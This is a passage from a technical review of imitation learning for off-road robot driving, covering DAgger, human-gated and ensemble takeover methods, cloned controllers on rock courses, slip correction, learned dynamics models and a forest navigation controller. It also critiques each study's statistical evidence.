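Training and test images differed for both methods, because the light changed and the car took different paths. Pan and colleagues then plotted the values in each network's last hidden layer, which the network combines into a command. They used t-SNE, which draws complex data on a plane and tries to keep similar items together. The values from training and test drives overlapped in the DAgger network but not in the cloned one, which could explain why the cloned network failed in unfamiliar spots. Some overlap is unsurprising, however, because the DAgger network had trained on drives that it partly controlled.

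The deeper layers responded most to the track boundaries and to parts of a building, and hardly at all to grass and dirt. The building is a useful landmark only on that circuit. All the tests took place on the training track, so they don't show whether the network could drive on another one.

Networks given the wheel speeds as well as the image imitated the controller more closely than networks given only the image. A single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. But Pan and colleagues compared the networks by their imitation error on cloned data, a measure that can't detect whether a network merely repeats the last throttle command.

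### Labelling without feeling the car respond

In DAgger's basic form, the expert's commands are recorded but do not control the car. A controller can still compute its command 50 times a second, but a person steers by feel, turning the wheel and easing off when the car slides. Without that feedback, a driver who turns left and notices no response is likely to turn further left, and the recording then contains a sharper turn than the situation required.

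Labelling recorded images afterwards avoids the false feedback, but the person labelling then gets no feedback at all. Pan and colleagues note in their workshop paper that a single frame lacks the motion information an off-road driver needs. They conclude that DAgger with human labels may perform no better than plain cloning. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act on memory as well as what they see, so the same person may label the same situation differently on two occasions.

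Pan, Cheng and colleagues did use a human driver for obstacle avoidance in *Deep AutoRally*, because a cost function that takes raw images as input is hard to write. They recommend plain cloning for such tasks. The car avoided obstacles at 4 to 5 metres per second, but they give no collision count. AutoRally supports the lesson that a policy needs examples from the situations it encounters when it drives, but it does not show that people can label those situations well at 50 commands a second.

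### Letting an unfinished policy drive

DAgger also requires a half-trained policy to drive the real machine. One bad decision could lead to weeks of repairs for the AutoRally team, so a supervisor used a remote control or a stop button to end any run that was about to crash. Stopping these runs protected the car, but the team also left them out of the training data, which removed the situations closest to failure, where corrections would have been most valuable. The paper doesn't say how many runs the team discarded.

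Random mixing also meant that the network drove only briefly at a time. In the first round, it drove for an average of 1.7 steps before the controller's next turn, or about 20 centimetres at 6 metres per second. In the third round, it drove for about 4.6 steps, or 56 centimetres. The network almost never drove for a full second without the controller, yet it later had to drive alone for a minute. The small deviations in these data were evidently enough on a smooth track. Among boulders, a robot may not get far enough in 56 centimetres to reach the situations in which it gets stuck.

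### Who decides on a takeover

Random mixing chooses at random whether the expert or the learner drives. The expert's share of control usually falls from round to round, so the early policies do not drive alone. Mixing can also improve the data. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a small share of expert control freed the player from places where it would otherwise have kept recording the same useless position. But the random choice ignores danger, so the learner may be in control at the edge of a drop. Theory also gives little support for mixing, because every round in which the expert's share exceeds 1/*T* counts fully against the guarantee.

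Mixing is especially awkward for a human expert. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a person whose commands take effect only some of the time perceives a lag in the controls. People tend to overcorrect for such a lag, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overreacting to its delayed response.

In their alternative, Human-Gated DAgger, the policy drives until a human supervisor judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes full control, drives back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the frames from the takeover go into the training data. This avoids the fault in the DAVE team's first corrections, which mostly taught the network to go straight.

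Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. They first trained every policy by cloning on 10,000 frames, then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or further cloning. DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, and they suspect the perceived lag was the cause. They also trained and tested on a full-sized car, with real steering but simulated obstacles.

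| Training method, full-sized car | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Human-Gated DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the published rates, the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into the counts. Collisions were harmless because the obstacles were simulated, and a second person was ready to stop the car. On rough ground, simulated rocks could train a robot to steer around obstacles, but they would not tilt it or trap its wheels.

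A human gate protects the vehicle only when the supervisor notices danger and reacts in time. At 6 metres per second, the vehicle travels 3 metres during a half-second delay, which is the full width of AutoRally's track. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger quickly. A wheel sinking into soft soil, for example, may give no visible warning until it is too late to drive out. The training data also begin at the takeover, so they show how to escape from a bad position but not which earlier command would have avoided it. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply either, because nobody labels the situations in which the supervisor doesn't intervene.

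In EnsembleDAgger, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer proposed in 2018, software determines whether the learner or the expert drives. Several networks learn the same task, and the software uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. According to Kelly and colleagues, the learner may drive only while this uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise the expert drives. The method doesn't specify how to choose the threshold.

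Kelly and colleagues use a similar measure and learn a threshold from the supervisor's behaviour. If *C*<sub>t</sub> is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs at step *t*, the doubt is

$$d_t=\|\operatorname{diag}(C_t)\|_2$$

With variances of 0.04 for steering and 0.03 for speed, for example, the doubt is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. They recorded the doubt at each human takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values, because the later policies most resembled the final one. In simulation, the final policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations where its doubt was below the threshold, and 7.5 where it was above. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, not to trigger takeovers.

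Disagreement between the networks gives no protection when they all make the same mistake. If grass is safe ground in every recording, they will probably all treat grass that hides a rock as safe too. A software gate also hands control to a person at a moment they didn't choose, possibly halfway through a slide. A controller like AutoRally's could take over within one step, but a person first has to understand what is happening.

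Variants of DAgger that appeared in 2024 use conformal prediction to choose the threshold for a takeover. Conformal prediction sets an error limit from past cases in which the right answer is known. With 99 labelled situations, the next error has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the ninetieth-smallest past error, provided the new situation comes from the same source as the old ones. A robot can ask for help when the resulting range of plausible commands is too wide. The software still decides when to hand over control, but it uses a calibrated limit.

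The old errors may no longer be representative once the policy is retrained or the robot drives on new ground. Updating the limit with each new label can correct for this, but only after the errors have happened. A 90 per cent rate is also an average over all situations, so if ledges are rare, the policy's error could exceed the limit on every ledge while still staying within it 90 per cent of the time overall.

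### Moving the mistakes into a simulator

Training in a simulator with a planning program as the expert avoids human labelling and damage to the robot. *NavOL* (Wei, Gu and Zhang, 2026) trains an indoor navigation policy this way. The planner has a complete map of each simulated building and computes the best path from wherever the robot has strayed. The robot follows the policy's output 80 per cent of the time and the planner's path the rest.

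Each round runs 256 simulated robots for 128 steps, which gives 32,768 labelled situations, nearly three times as many as AutoRally's entire data set. Wei and colleagues discard the data after each round to speed up training, whereas DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) accumulates it. Each label is a short path of waypoints for a separate controller to follow, rather than a motor command.

The policy can collide with simulated walls as often as training requires, but the training scenes are furnished rooms where the planner's map marks every walkable surface correctly. For AutoRally's dirt track, the simulator would also have to reproduce how the tyres slide on a surface that changes from run to run, and any error in that model would enter the training data along with the corrections.

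## Small robots on boulders and loose ground

AutoRally's track was smooth with soft edges, whereas Datar and colleagues cloned controllers for two small robots that had to climb piles of rock more than twice their height. They built a four-wheeler and a six-wheeler, recorded a person driving each one, and tested both cloned controllers on both robots. The controller trained on the four-wheeler's recordings did better on both, even though the six-wheeler is the more capable machine. How a person drives during the demonstrations may therefore matter more than which robot they drive, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the totals.

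Wheel slip adds another problem, because even a perfectly copied command can then produce the wrong motion.

### Two robots and four controllers

The Verti-6-Wheeler has a third axle and is 86 centimetres long, compared with 52 for the Verti-4-Wheeler. Both are 25 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, have all-wheel drive and carry the same model of depth camera.

The operator recorded 50 runs (46,667 frames) with the six-wheeler and 64 runs (70,143 frames) with the four-wheeler. The six-wheeler was easy to drive. The operator mostly drove straight, slowed before a rise and steered only around very difficult rocks or ditches. The four-wheeler took much more effort because the operator had to make constant fine adjustments to speed and steering.

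Datar and colleagues trained their depth-image network separately on each data set. They compared the two cloned controllers with two hand-written ones. The simplest drives forward at 0.5 metres per second and uses no sensors. The other follows rules based on how people drive off-road:

1. Drive forward at 0.5 metres per second.
2. If the robot has been stuck for 2 seconds, gradually raise the wheel speed to 0.75 metres per second.
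3. If it is still stuck after 3 more seconds, reverse for 2 seconds.
4. Drive forward again at the higher speed, steering 18 degrees left for 2 seconds and then 18 degrees right for 2 seconds.

All four controllers used low gear and locked differentials. A differential lets the wheels on an axle turn at different speeds, which helps in bends. On rocks, however, a wheel off the ground would spin freely while the wheel on the ground lost its drive. Locking the differential makes both wheels turn at the same speed.

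The rules need sensors that detect when the robot has stopped moving, but the cloned network has no such input. If the robot gets stuck, its depth image hardly changes, so the network keeps giving nearly the same command. A policy that sees only one image at a time can't measure how long the robot has been stuck, so it can't learn a routine like steps 2 to 4.

### 240 runs over the rocks

Datar and colleagues arranged the rocks into three courses. They added wooden blocks, which were not in the training data, to the difficult course. Each controller drove each robot over each course ten times, with runs in both directions. A run failed if the robot got stuck or tipped over.

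| Robot and course | Constant speed | Rules | Cloned from six-wheeler's data | Cloned from four-wheeler's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-wheeler, easy | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Six-wheeler, medium | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Six-wheeler, difficult | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| **Six-wheeler, total of 30** | **14** | **23** | **24** | **29** |
| Four-wheeler, easy | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Four-wheeler, medium | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
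| Four-wheeler, difficult | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| **Four-wheeler, total of 30** | **13** | **17** | **13** | **24** |

The controller cloned from the four-wheeler's data succeeded in 53 of its 60 runs, compared with 40 for the rules, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But the controller cloned from the six-wheeler's data did no better than the rules on the six-wheeler, and no better than driving blindly at constant speed on the four-wheeler.

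In most cases the cloned controllers also had the shortest average times, counting only successful runs. On the easy course, the six-wheeler took 11.6 seconds with the controller cloned from the four-wheeler's data and 19.2 seconds with the rules. According to Datar and colleagues, the networks had learned to slow down for rugged patches, while the hand-written controllers could drive aggressively.

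### Why the weaker robot's recordings worked better

Datar and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the demonstrations. The operator had to drive the four-wheeler carefully, so its recordings show how to place the wheels and when to slow down. The six-wheeler could get through even when driven carelessly, so there is less to learn from its recordings. On this account, both robots do better when trained on the four-wheeler's recordings.

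The small samples limit how well the figures support this. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 55 to 99.7 per cent for nine successes in ten runs, and about 26 to 88 per cent for six in ten. The comparison on the difficult course with the six-wheeler, 9 successes against 6, therefore shows little by itself.

The totals are more informative, especially for the four-wheeler. If its two cloned controllers were equally good, a gap as large as 24 against 13 would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the six-wheeler's gap of 29 against 24 gives about 10 per cent. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, although each robot repeatedly drove over the same rocks from the same starting position. They also ignore chance differences in training, because only one network was trained on each data set.

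The four-wheeler's trouble with the six-wheeler's data has a simpler explanation, that the robots differ in what they can do. Driving straight at a rock may carry six wheels over it and leave four wheels stuck, however carefully the operator drove. This difference can't explain why the six-wheeler did better with the four-wheeler's data than with its own. Only that result points to the quality of the demonstrations, but it is the weaker of the two and could still be chance.

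Other differences between the data sets could also have helped. The four-wheeler's set has 50 per cent more frames, and its commands vary more. That variety matters regardless of the operator's care, because a network trained mostly on frames of straight driving may hardly steer at all, as DAVE's first corrections had shown. Removing frames from the larger set to match the smaller one would test the effect of size. Asking the operator to drive the six-wheeler as cautiously as the four-wheeler would test the effect of care. Datar and colleagues report neither experiment.

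If their explanation is right, an operator who wants good recordings should choose ground that is difficult for the robot, or a less capable robot. When a robot can finish its runs despite the operator's mistakes, the recordings may contain many mistakes that go unnoticed because no run fails.

### Outdoor ground that a person could drive

Datar and colleagues also tested both robots outdoors, on ground with larger boulders, wider ditches between the rocks and steeper slopes than the indoor course. The cloned controllers coped with rocks about the size of those indoors but sometimes got stuck on large boulders, in wide ditches and on steep slopes. The hand-written controllers drove smoothly over pebbles but often got stuck on large, jagged boulders.

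Human operators could drive the robots over this ground by remote control, so the failures came from the controllers rather than the robots' mechanical limits. Datar and colleagues give no counts for the outdoor runs, so they don't show how much the success rate fell. They suggest modelling which ground the robot can cross, or how it moves over that ground, instead of leaving a policy to learn both implicitly.

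### Learning how the robot moves

Three of the same researchers tried the second suggestion a few months later. In *Learning to Model and Plan for Wheeled Mobility on Vertically Challenging Terrain*, they used recordings from the same data sets to learn what the ground does to the robot instead of what the driver did. Such a dynamics model has the form

$$x_{t+1}=f_\theta(x_t,u_t,m_t)$$

where *x* is the robot's position, height, heading, roll and pitch, *u* is the command, and *m* is a height map of the ground under and just ahead of the robot.

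To reduce the amount of training data needed, they learned only part of this function. A standard formula for steered vehicles predicts the next position and heading, and the height map supplies the height. A small network then predicts roll and pitch from two patches of the map, one at the current position and one at the next. About 30 minutes of driving per robot was enough to train the network.

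A planner uses the model to compare possible routes. For each of 11 steering angles, it predicts the robot's motion for five seconds at 0.1 metres per second and gives the route a penalty. The penalty rises with roll, pitch, changes in height and distance from the goal, and falls with forward progress. The planner keeps the first part of the best route and repeats the search from there, up to ten times. It replans twice a second, so the robot can recover from small prediction errors.

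When the recordings include a near-accident, a cloned policy learns to repeat the command that almost tipped the robot over, whereas the dynamics model learns that, on that ground, the command leads to a large roll angle, which the planner then avoids. Careless driving therefore does less harm to the dynamics model, provided the recordings cover enough kinds of ground.

The paper compared the planner with a cloned policy on both robots, with five runs on each course.

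| Robot and course | Successes, cloned policy | Successes, planner | Mean time, cloned policy (s) | Mean time, planner (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-wheeler, easy | 5 | 5 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| Six-wheeler, medium | 3 | 4 | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| Six-wheeler, difficult | 1 | 4 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| Four-wheeler, easy | 2 | 2 | 18.0 | 27.5 |
| Four-wheeler, medium | 1 | 2 | 16.0 | 32.5 |
| Four-wheeler, difficult | 0 | 0 | – | – |

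Over all 30 runs, the planner succeeded 17 times and the cloned policy 12 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The abstract's claim of an improvement in success rate of up to 60 per cent comes from the six-wheeler's difficult course, where successes rose from one in five to four in five.

The evidence on stability is more consistent. The average roll angle was 25 to 37 per cent lower with the planner in all five comparisons. Pitch was lower in three and higher in two. But the planner drove more slowly. Assuming both covered the full 3.1 metres of the six-wheeler's easy course, the planner averaged about 0.13 metres per second and the cloned policy 0.20. A slower robot bounces less and has more time to correct its path. Running the cloned policy at the planner's speed would have shown how much of the improvement came from planning.

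These courses were also harder than the earlier ones. The rocks reached 60 centimetres instead of 50, and both hand-written controllers failed every run, although they had succeeded in 67 of 120 on the earlier courses. The labels "easy" and "difficult" therefore apply only to one arrangement of the rocks, and success rates from different papers are not comparable even on the same test course.

Outdoors, the cloned policy rolled the robot over on rocks unlike those in its training data, while the planner got both robots across. The paper presents this as a demonstration and doesn't report the number of runs. The result fits the idea that the relationship between the shape of the ground and the robot's tilt carries over to new places better than a driver's commands do.

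### Reinforcement learning on the same robot

Xu and colleagues compared the policy they had trained by reinforcement learning with two simple planners. On the roughest simulated ground, the policy succeeded in 15 of 25 runs and the planners in 10 and 12. The team then showed the policy driving the real four-wheeler but did not count successes.

In that experiment the training ground became rougher in four fixed stages. Xu, Pan and Xiao (2024), in *VertiSelector*, let the learning program choose the ground. During training, a second network predicts *V*, the total future reward from each situation. The error of that prediction after one step is

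$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where *r* is the reward for the step and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the network predicts 10, the robot then earns a reward of 1, and the new prediction is 4 because a wheel has slipped into a gap. With γ = 0.99, the error is about −5. Large errors mean that the outcome on this piece of ground was hard to predict, so the program sends the robot back there more often. It also revisits ground it hasn't used for a while, so that the policy doesn't lose what it learned there.

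In simulation, this policy succeeded in 32 of 50 runs, compared with 26 for a policy trained in fixed stages and 20 for the group's 2023 planner. On the real four-wheeler, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on an easy course, 7 of 10 on a medium course and 5 of 10 on a hard course. The policy trained in fixed stages succeeded in 9, 6 and 0 runs on the same courses.

*VertiSelector* did not include a cloned policy. Its total of 20 out of 30 is lower than the 24 that the cloned four-wheeler controller reached in 2023, but the rocks had moved between the two tests, so the totals do not show which method is better.

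Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *Verti-Bench*, a simulated test in which every driving system faces the same ground. They ran ten systems on the same 1,000 tasks, over terrain that included slopes, boulders, trees, snow, mud and sand. Every system received perfect maps, and none of the learned systems had trained in these environments.

| System | Success (%) | Stuck (%) | Rolled over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
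| Best planner with a learned dynamics model | 58.4 | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| Simple controller that steers along a given path | 48.8 | 36.5 | 14.7 |
| Best policy from reinforcement learning | 41.8 | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| The group's planner from 2023 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 18.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without staged training | 10.0 | 75.7 | 14.3 |

The two best systems both combined a planner with a more accurate model of how the vehicle moves. The planner that had outperformed cloning on the rocks did worse here than a controller that ignores the shape of the ground. Each of the ten systems rolled over in 14 to 19 per cent of runs, and none of the learned models made rollovers much rarer. The choice of method mainly changed how often the vehicle got stuck.

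None of the ten systems was a cloned policy either, although the benchmark comes with four hours of driving by four people. The team removed every run that ended with the vehicle stuck or overturned. A separate data set holds the last ten seconds before each failure. Copying the commands in it would be harmful, but an engineer could use the data to learn which places a planner should avoid.

### When the same command gives a different motion

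In the constant-speed runs of Datar and colleagues, the six-wheeler moved much more slowly than commanded. At 0.5 metres per second, it should have crossed the 3.1-metre course in about six seconds, but its successful runs on the easy course took 20.7 seconds on average. Climbing up and down lengthened the path somewhat, and the robot probably spent much of the extra time with its wheels spinning or straining against a rock.

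Behavioural cloning records the driver's commands, but crossing the ground depends on the robot's actual motion, which slip reduces. Suppose a driver commands 0.5 m/s on firm gravel with a slip ratio of 0.1, so the robot moves at 0.45 m/s. On looser gravel with a slip ratio of 0.4, a policy that copies the command perfectly moves the robot at only 0.30 m/s. The policy would have to command 0.75 m/s to reproduce the original motion.

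Uneven slip also changes the robot's direction. Suppose a robot that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds commands 0.5 metres per second on both sides, but the left wheels slip by 10% and the right wheels by 30%. The left side then moves at 0.45 metres per second and the right side at 0.35. If the two sides are half a metre apart, the robot turns right by about 11 degrees every second, despite the command to go straight. Small errors like this arise even when the imitation error is zero, and they can compound like any others.

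In *Robot Adaptation for Generating Consistent Navigational Behaviors over Unstructured Off-Road Terrain*, Siva, Wigness and colleagues (2021) count slip, heavy loads and low tyre pressure as setbacks, meaning anything that stops a robot from moving as intended. They measure the difference between intended and actual motion and use it to correct the next command, without modelling each cause.

Their robot was a Husky, a commercial four-wheeled vehicle, with a camera, a laser scanner and motion sensors. Human operators drove it as fast as they safely could. The controller computes its output as

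$$y=W^{\top}x+U^{\top}e+\tilde v$$

The first term imitates the driver. In it, *x* contains colour images of the ground and its height over the last 15 frames, or half a second, and *W* holds learned weights. In the second term, *e* lists the differences between intended and actual motion over the same half second, and the weights *U* turn them into a correction. The last term predicts the correction needed at the next step. The program learns *W* and *U* together and pushes the weights of unhelpful sensors and time steps towards zero.

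If the robot is commanded to move at 0.5 metres per second and the laser scanner measures 0.4, the slip ratio is 0.2. Raising the command to 0.625 restores the intended speed if the slip ratio stays the same. At a slip ratio of 0.8, the command would have to be 2.5 metres per second, and at a ratio of 1 the robot would not move forward at any commanded speed. On soft soil, spinning the wheels faster may also dig the robot in.

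The correction worked best with a history of 15 to 20 frames, and worst with fewer than 5 or more than 30. A very short history may contain mostly noise, and a long one includes frames from ground the robot has already left.

### What the correction changed

Siva and colleagues tested the controller on ten-metre tracks that each had one kind of ground, and then, without further training, on tracks where the ground changed or was mixed. They compared it with other methods, including an earlier controller learned from demonstration and TRAL, which learns to represent terrain and imitate the driver at the same time but does not correct for slip. They counted a run as a failure if the robot flipped over or an obstacle stopped it.

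| Ground | Failures in 10, earlier controller | Failures in 10, TRAL | Failures in 10, with correction | Mean time, earlier controller (s) | Mean time, with correction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| Sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| Gravel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 20.2 |
| Medium rocks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33.2 | 28.4 |
| Large rocks | 6 | 2 | 1 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Grass, then medium rocks | 5 | 2 | 1 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
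| Grass, then large rocks | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Mixed ground, site 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Mixed ground, site 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 23.1 | 28.5 |
| **Total of 90** | **25** | **11** | **10** | | |

The earlier controller was faster on large rocks and on all four mixed tracks, and it failed more often on three of these five tracks. Siva and colleagues conclude that its emphasis on speed made it unreliable. The times don't support this well, because they include only successful runs, and the earlier controller had just two of those on the track from grass to large rocks. It also failed more often on medium rocks, even though it was slower there.

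Another version of learning from demonstration combined several kinds of sensor data but was no more reliable, failing 34 times in 90.

The comparison with TRAL is the fairest test of the slip correction, and the totals were almost equal, at 10 failures against 11. TRAL also achieved most of the improvement over the earlier controller, so that improvement probably came from a better description of the terrain or a better way of learning from the driver.

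The correction brought the robot's motion closer to the planned motion. On the track from grass to large rocks, the mismatch fell from 68.9 with TRAL to 51.2, but both controllers failed three times. On the second mixed site, the mismatch was 16 per cent lower than with the earlier controller, and both failed in half their runs. Following a command more accurately helps only if the command suits the ground, because a robot that precisely follows a bad line over a boulder can still get stuck.

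The effect was small on sand, where the mismatch fell only from 4.72 to 4.55 and neither controller failed. Siva and colleagues did not report slip for each surface, so the robot may have slipped little on that track. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about rocks than about deep, soft soil.

### Predicting the motion before driving

Siva and colleagues' correction responds mainly to slip that has already happened. Their controller uses the last half second of history, during which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 25 centimetres. That may be far enough to move from firm ground into a soft patch. In *Verti-WM*, Pan, Xu and Xiao (2026) instead predict how each command will move the robot on the ground ahead, and train a policy on these predictions.

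They combine two models. One is a neural network trained on hard ground. The other uses equations for how wheels sink into soil and shear it, with learned soil properties. A further network, called a gate, looks at the terrain, the command and both predictions and decides how to combine them. If *a* is the movement predicted by the hard-ground model and *b* the movement predicted by the soil model, the result is

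$$a+\alpha\,(b-a)$$

The result is the hard-ground prediction at α = 0 and the soil prediction at α = 1. If the hard-ground model predicts 5 centimetres of forward movement in a tenth of a second and the soil model predicts 2, α = 0.5 gives a combined prediction of 3.5 centimetres. The gate can set α to any value between −1 and 2, so it can also correct an error that both models share. In the same example, α = 1.5 gives only 0.5 centimetres, which would suit a robot that is almost stuck. The gate sets α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement, tilt and heading.

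The combined model works as a learned simulator. From a starting position, it predicts the next position, looks up the ground there on a map and repeats. A policy can learn by trial and error within these predictions 23.6 times as fast as in the physics simulator. On that simulator's mixed terrain, the combined model's prediction error was 34.6 per cent lower than that of a purely learned model and 21.7 per cent lower than that of a physics-based one.

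For the real four-wheeler, the team trained a separate version on 120 drives, about 70 minutes in total. This version succeeded in 80 per cent of its real runs, compared with 40 per cent for a policy trained in the physics simulator and used on the robot without adjustment. Differences between simulated and real ground are a likely reason for the gap. *VertiSelector*, for example, used the same friction everywhere in its simulator, although the grip of real rock varies from place to place.

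Seventy minutes is not much more driving than the cloned four-wheeler controller needed. Its 70,143 frames amount to roughly 50 minutes, judging by the frame rate in the group's later work. But *Verti-WM* also needs a map of the height and type of the ground, which the cloned controller did not need. If the map marks a soft patch as firm, the model may predict too little slip there, and the policy will train on a motion that the real robot cannot produce.

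## A cloned controller in off-trail forest

The rock courses of Datar and colleagues were about three metres long, and the controller only had to reach the other end. Tremblay and colleagues at McGill University wanted a robot to explore whole patches of forest without trails, where fallen trees force detours. In *Topological mapping for traversability-aware long-range navigation in off-road terrain*, a planner and a separate network chose the next point, and they used behavioural cloning only to drive the few metres to it. At two new sites, a supervisor had to intervene once every 28 metres on average, and fewer than half of the interventions were due to the controller.

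### A map of points and a network that judges paths

The robot was a Husky, the same model that Siva and colleagues used. It had wide-angle cameras facing left, front and right, and a precise GPS receiver. A Husky can't climb over large fallen trees or drive through mud or streams.

Its map has no heights or terrain costs. It is a set of points, each with a GPS position and, once the robot has been there, the pictures it took. Links join nearby points, and a network judges whether the robot can drive along each link. The robot explores in a loop:

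1. The program divides the area into cells of 2 by 2 metres and puts a target point in every unvisited cell next to a visited one.
2. The network judges from the camera images whether a safe path leads to each target.
3. The planner picks the target that the robot could reach soonest over passable links, including the time it needs to turn.
4. The controller receives the first point on that route as its goal.
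5. When the robot arrives, runs out of time or needs an intervention, the program plans again.

To train the network, the team labelled 5,534 links by hand as passable or impassable. For links between visited points, the labelling screen showed the pictures from both ends. The team also labelled links to places the robot had not visited, which added impassable examples.

### A goal taken from the operator's own path

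Five times a second, the controller receives the last five frames, which cover one second and contain the images from all three cameras, the robot's motion and its past commands. It also receives the goal's position relative to the robot. DINOv2, a large image network already trained by other researchers, condenses the images, and further layers compute the next five pairs of forward speed and turning rate.

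The robot carries out only the first pair before the controller computes five new ones. If it carried out all five, it would drive for a second, covering up to a metre at full speed, without responding to new images. According to the theory of action chunking, carrying out a whole block is better only for a robot that stays stable without feedback.

The paper gives a speed range of 0 to 1 metre per second, which excludes reverse, and a turning rate of 0 to 1 radian per second, which taken literally would allow turns in only one direction. The ranges may therefore be loosely stated. If the controller really can't reverse, it can't back away from a tree it has hit.

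An operator who drives around a forest doesn't record a goal for each command. The team therefore filled in the goals afterwards, using the places the robot went on to reach. Researchers call this *hindsight relabelling*. Training minimises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\big\|\pi_\theta(h_t,\,g_{t,k})-a_{t:t+4}\big\|^2$$

where *h*<sub>t</sub> is the last second of images, motion and commands, and *a*<sub>t:t+4</sub> are the operator's next five commands. The goal *g*<sub>t,k</sub> is the robot's position *k* steps later, as seen from its position at step *t*. The largest *k* is 25, or five seconds.

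Suppose the operator starts to steer left around a tree two metres ahead. After one second the robot has moved 0.7 metres forward and 0.3 metres to the left, and after four seconds it is past the tree, 3 metres straight ahead of where it started. Both positions can serve as the goal for the same left turn, so one recording provides many training examples.

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) gives a reason to treat relabelled runs as expert data. If success means only being at the goal when the run ends, every run is a successful example of reaching the place where it ended. This reasoning fails if the aim is to arrive as fast as possible. A run that scraped past a tree also counts as much as a clean one, because success doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

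The driver doesn't have to be human or an expert at reaching goals. In *Vision-Based Goal-Conditioned Policies for Underwater Navigation in the Presence of Obstacles* (2020), which the McGill team cites for the technique, a policy trained by imitation explored on its own, and software relabelled its runs. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) draws the new goal from anywhere in the rest of the run. The forest controller's five-second limit instead keeps goals within about five metres, which suits a planner that supplies nearby points.

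Every relabelled goal is a place the robot reached, so the controller has no training examples of what to do with a goal on the far side of a log it can't cross. It depends on the path-judging network to reject such goals.

### Thirty-four hours of driving

The operators first drove 8.5 kilometres by hand in late summer and autumn 2023, including some snowy days, and in spring 2024. This took 24 hours of driving, so they averaged about 0.1 metres per second, a tenth of the controller's top speed. In summer 2024 the trained system drove another 2 kilometres in 10 hours while a person supervised and intervened when necessary. The team added these runs to the cloning data and retrained the system.

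Like DAgger, this second phase collects data from situations the policy itself reaches, but without an expert's command for each one. The relabelled runs seem to include stretches where the policy was driving, and the commands recorded there are the policy's own. If the robot pushed through a sapling and carried on, relabelling would turn that into an example of how to reach the ground behind the sapling.

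Tremblay and colleagues noticed that the controller improved steadily as the data grew, and they expect more driving to improve it further. They did not test this in a controlled comparison. The ground may have become easier over those weeks, or the supervisor may have become more willing to wait before intervening. Driving an early and a late version of the controller over the same routes would separate these effects. An improvement is plausible, since Dashora, Jung and colleagues measured one when they retrained on recorded corrections.

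### One intervention every 28 metres

The test sites were in the Gault Nature Reserve, a mountain near Montreal. Site A was next to the training area but did not overlap it. Site B was a few kilometres away at the foot of the mountain. It had a steep slope and an older forest full of very large fallen trees.

Each site covered 400 square metres, the area of a 20-metre square. The robot visited every cell it could reach and drove 700 metres in total, so it must have crossed much of the same ground repeatedly. "Long-range" in the paper's title describes what the map is designed for, not the size of these sites.

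In 20 minutes at each site, the supervisor intervened 13 times at site A and 12 times at site B. The more difficult forest did not produce more interventions, but the counts are too small to show that the two sites were equally hard for the robot. If interventions come at a constant average rate, 25 in 700 metres are consistent with a true average of one every 19 to 43 metres (95 per cent confidence interval).

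| Cause | Interventions | Main kind of failure | Metres per intervention without this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, mostly hitting small trees | 11 | Imitation | 50 |
| Wrong judgement that a path exists | 9 | Perception | 44 |
| Branches that could catch the GPS antenna | 5 | Memory | 35 |

The last column assumes that a fix removes every intervention of one kind and causes no new ones. Even then, no single fix would double the distance.

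### Why the controller hit small trees

The path-judging network determines only whether a way through exists. The controller has to find that way among small trees, and it often drove into them instead of going around. The paper does not investigate why, but the training method suggests several explanations.

The operator steered left around some small trees and right around similar ones, and training with squared error may have averaged these turns into driving straight ahead. A controller that outputs several candidate paths could instead pick one side.

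Relabelling may also have taught the controller to ignore the tree. In the example above, the goal one second ahead lies on the detour itself, so steering towards it gives the right command even without the images. The controller needs the images only for the more distant goal, behind the tree. When the planner later supplies a goal behind a small tree, the rule "steer towards the goal" causes a collision. Training more often on distant goals would make this rule match the recorded driving less well.

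The controller may also have learned to repeat the past commands in its input, or the recordings may contain too few images of a tree trunk just ahead of the bumper. Recording corrections at takeovers would supply some of those images.

These explanations call for different fixes, and a simple experiment could help tell them apart. The team could place the robot in front of a small tree with the goal directly behind it, record the controller's output, then remove the tree and record the output again. If the output hardly changes, the controller is not using the image of the tree. If the output changes when the goal moves slightly to one side, averaging between left and right is more likely.

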